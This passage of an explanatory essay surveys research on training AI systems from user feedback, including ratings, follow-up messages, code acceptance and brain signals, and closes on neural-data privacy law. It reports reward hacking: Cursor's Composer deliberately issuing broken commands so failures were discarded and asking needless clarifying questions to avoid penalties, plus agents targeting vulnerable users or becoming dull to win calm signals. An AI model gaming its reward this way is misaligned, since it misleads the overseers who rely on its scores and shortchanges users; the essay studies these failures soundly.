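No real people took part, and another language model supplied most of the ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that one of their scenarios, in which users enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the chatbot higher, is unrealistic. Their experiments show what an agent can learn if some users give such ratings, but not how many real users would give them. The 2% result matters most for personalization, since an agent that adapts to each user has the information to treat vulnerable people differently.

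### Learning from what users do next

A chatbot can also learn from the next message instead of a rating. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's follow-up and measure how that changes the probability of each word, or part of a word, in its earlier answer:

signal = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

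In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If an unnecessary word had a probability of 0.4 before the complaint and 0.1 after it, its signal is ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. Nobody has to classify the complaint, because the model interprets it.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. One model with eight billion parameters improved on all five test scores by about one to three points. A smaller model gained eight points on a test of general helpfulness but lost one point on difficult prompts. The researchers used simulated users to test whether the method can adapt to individual tastes.

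The researchers also proved that the method maximises the user's hidden reward under idealised assumptions about how users respond. The difficulty lies in those assumptions. The researchers had to leave out about 6,000 conversations that ended after a single answer, and a user who leaves at that point may be satisfied or may have given up.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, measured how noisy follow-up messages are. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model did much worse. On full conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

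Even correctly identified praise can be a bad reward. In one of the two datasets, many of the messages that led to praise came from people who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' complaints and trained weaker models on the rewrites. With data from the same dataset, one model's score on short questions rose to 6.68, compared with 6.37 after training on new answers to randomly chosen messages. On longer, more complex questions, it scored 24.5, below both the 28.9 for the random sample and the 26.0 before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

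Users of coding assistants give a different kind of implicit feedback when they keep, change or delete the code. Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether people accepted the model's suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer they didn't want. That is an improvement, but it also shows that an agent can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions.

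Cursor's engineers later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits whole projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that its edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%. They also found two ways in which the model had exploited the reward:

- The training system discarded any example with an invalid command. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue a broken command on purpose, so it never received a bad reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
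- The model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The engineers noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward.

In both tricks, the model had learned to control whether a bad score reached it rather than to flatter anyone. A touch controller that discards recordings in which the user flinched has the same weakness.

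Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. The argument is correct, but that condition is hard to meet, and both tricks worked because the reward didn't meet it.

### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes the name *neuroadaptive overfitting* for a similar failure in systems that use brain signals. The system adapts to a short-term measure, such as low effort or quick acceptance, and gradually moves away from the user's lasting goals. In Nagarajan's notation, P is the short-term measure, G is a lasting goal chosen in advance, and the failure occurs when more or different assistance a has these effects:

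ΔP(a) > 0 while ΔG(a) < 0

The definition covers only systems that change their behaviour in response to the user. It excludes a fixed system that helps too much and a decoder that simply makes mistakes. A rehabilitation robot could fit the definition if it learned to do most of the movement because patients then finish sooner with less effort, although they need the effort to recover.

Nagarajan proposed that this failure could occur but ran no experiment, and it isn't known whether or how often it occurs in current systems. Nagarajan suggests testing for it by keeping the decoded brain signal the same while changing how the system assists, then later withdrawing the assistance to see what the user has retained.

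For the touch controller, P could be the decoder's score and G the setting the user would choose after a week. A controller that learns to avoid error responses might settle on the plain setting because it never startles the user, even if the user would have come to prefer the vibration.

Nagarajan proposes letting the system act quickly when the evidence is clear and little is at stake, and otherwise having it ask for confirmation or leave the decision to the user. This depends on the system estimating its own uncertainty, and that estimate would be low even if the decoder reliably detected something other than what the person wants.

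### Which signal is harder to game

The case for brain signals is that people can't easily fake them. A user may give a high rating to be polite, or praise a chatbot to steer it towards something harmful. An involuntary brain response that occurs within half a second is hard to control for either purpose.

An agent can still influence a signal that the person can't fake. An agent rewarded for a lack of surprise can become predictable, and one rewarded for calm can avoid everything difficult. This is also harder to correct because the user doesn't control the signal. Someone who notices that a chatbot is flattering them can give it a thumbs-down, but their brain may keep producing the relaxed responses that reward a controller even after they notice it has become dull.

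None of the published experiments discussed here gave the same agent both signals and a chance to exploit them, so it is too early to rank them. The evidence of gaming comes from ratings and behaviour, probably because companies train powerful agents on those and not on brain signals. The agent's freedom seems to matter more than which signal it uses. Open-ended conversation leaves much more room for manipulation than a choice of four touch settings.

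Whether the reward comes from explicit ratings or implicit signals, the best protection against rewarding the wrong thing is a measure that the agent never learns from, such as letting people choose between settings the next day, without time pressure. If the reward keeps rising but people don't choose the setting the agent selects most, the reward is wrong. This check would catch an agent that has only learned to win quick approval, but it would miss one that has changed people's tastes.

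### Consent and neural data

Ratings reveal little beyond what the user decides to share. A brain recording can reveal more, and the user can't choose which parts to leave out. *Neuroadaptive haptics* suggests processing recordings on the headset instead of sending them to a server, because they are sensitive and may identify the person. This protects the raw recording, but a list of decoded scores still shows what someone reacted to.

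Informed consent also changes the signal. The people who steered a cursor with their brain responses didn't know they were doing so, and those who watched the simulated taxi didn't know that a machine would learn from their faces. A product would have to tell its users that it learns from their reactions. They may then try to produce the reaction they think the agent needs, for example by frowning at a robot's camera to make it stop.

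Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but they define it differently. Colorado has treated it as sensitive since August 2024 and requires consent to process it, but only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. A controller that only adjusts vibration might therefore fall outside the rule. California has covered neural data since January 2025 and lets people limit some uses of it, but doesn't require consent beforehand. Connecticut's rule, in force since July 2026, requires consent but covers only the central nervous system, so it would apply to an electrode cap but probably not to a wristband that measures skin conductance. Connecticut's law also covers companies of any size that handle such data, whereas California's exempts many small ones.

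The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't name neural data, though its stricter rules for health data can apply. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't affect a touch controller for games at home, but it might affect the same controller in a headset for training employees, depending on whether scoring a "match" or "mismatch" counts as inferring an emotion.

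People can also ask a company to delete their data. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes consumer EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of a former senator who had bought one. Deleting a recording doesn't undo its effect on a decoder already trained on it, so a product that trains on its users' brain signals would also need a way to retrain the decoder without the deleted data.
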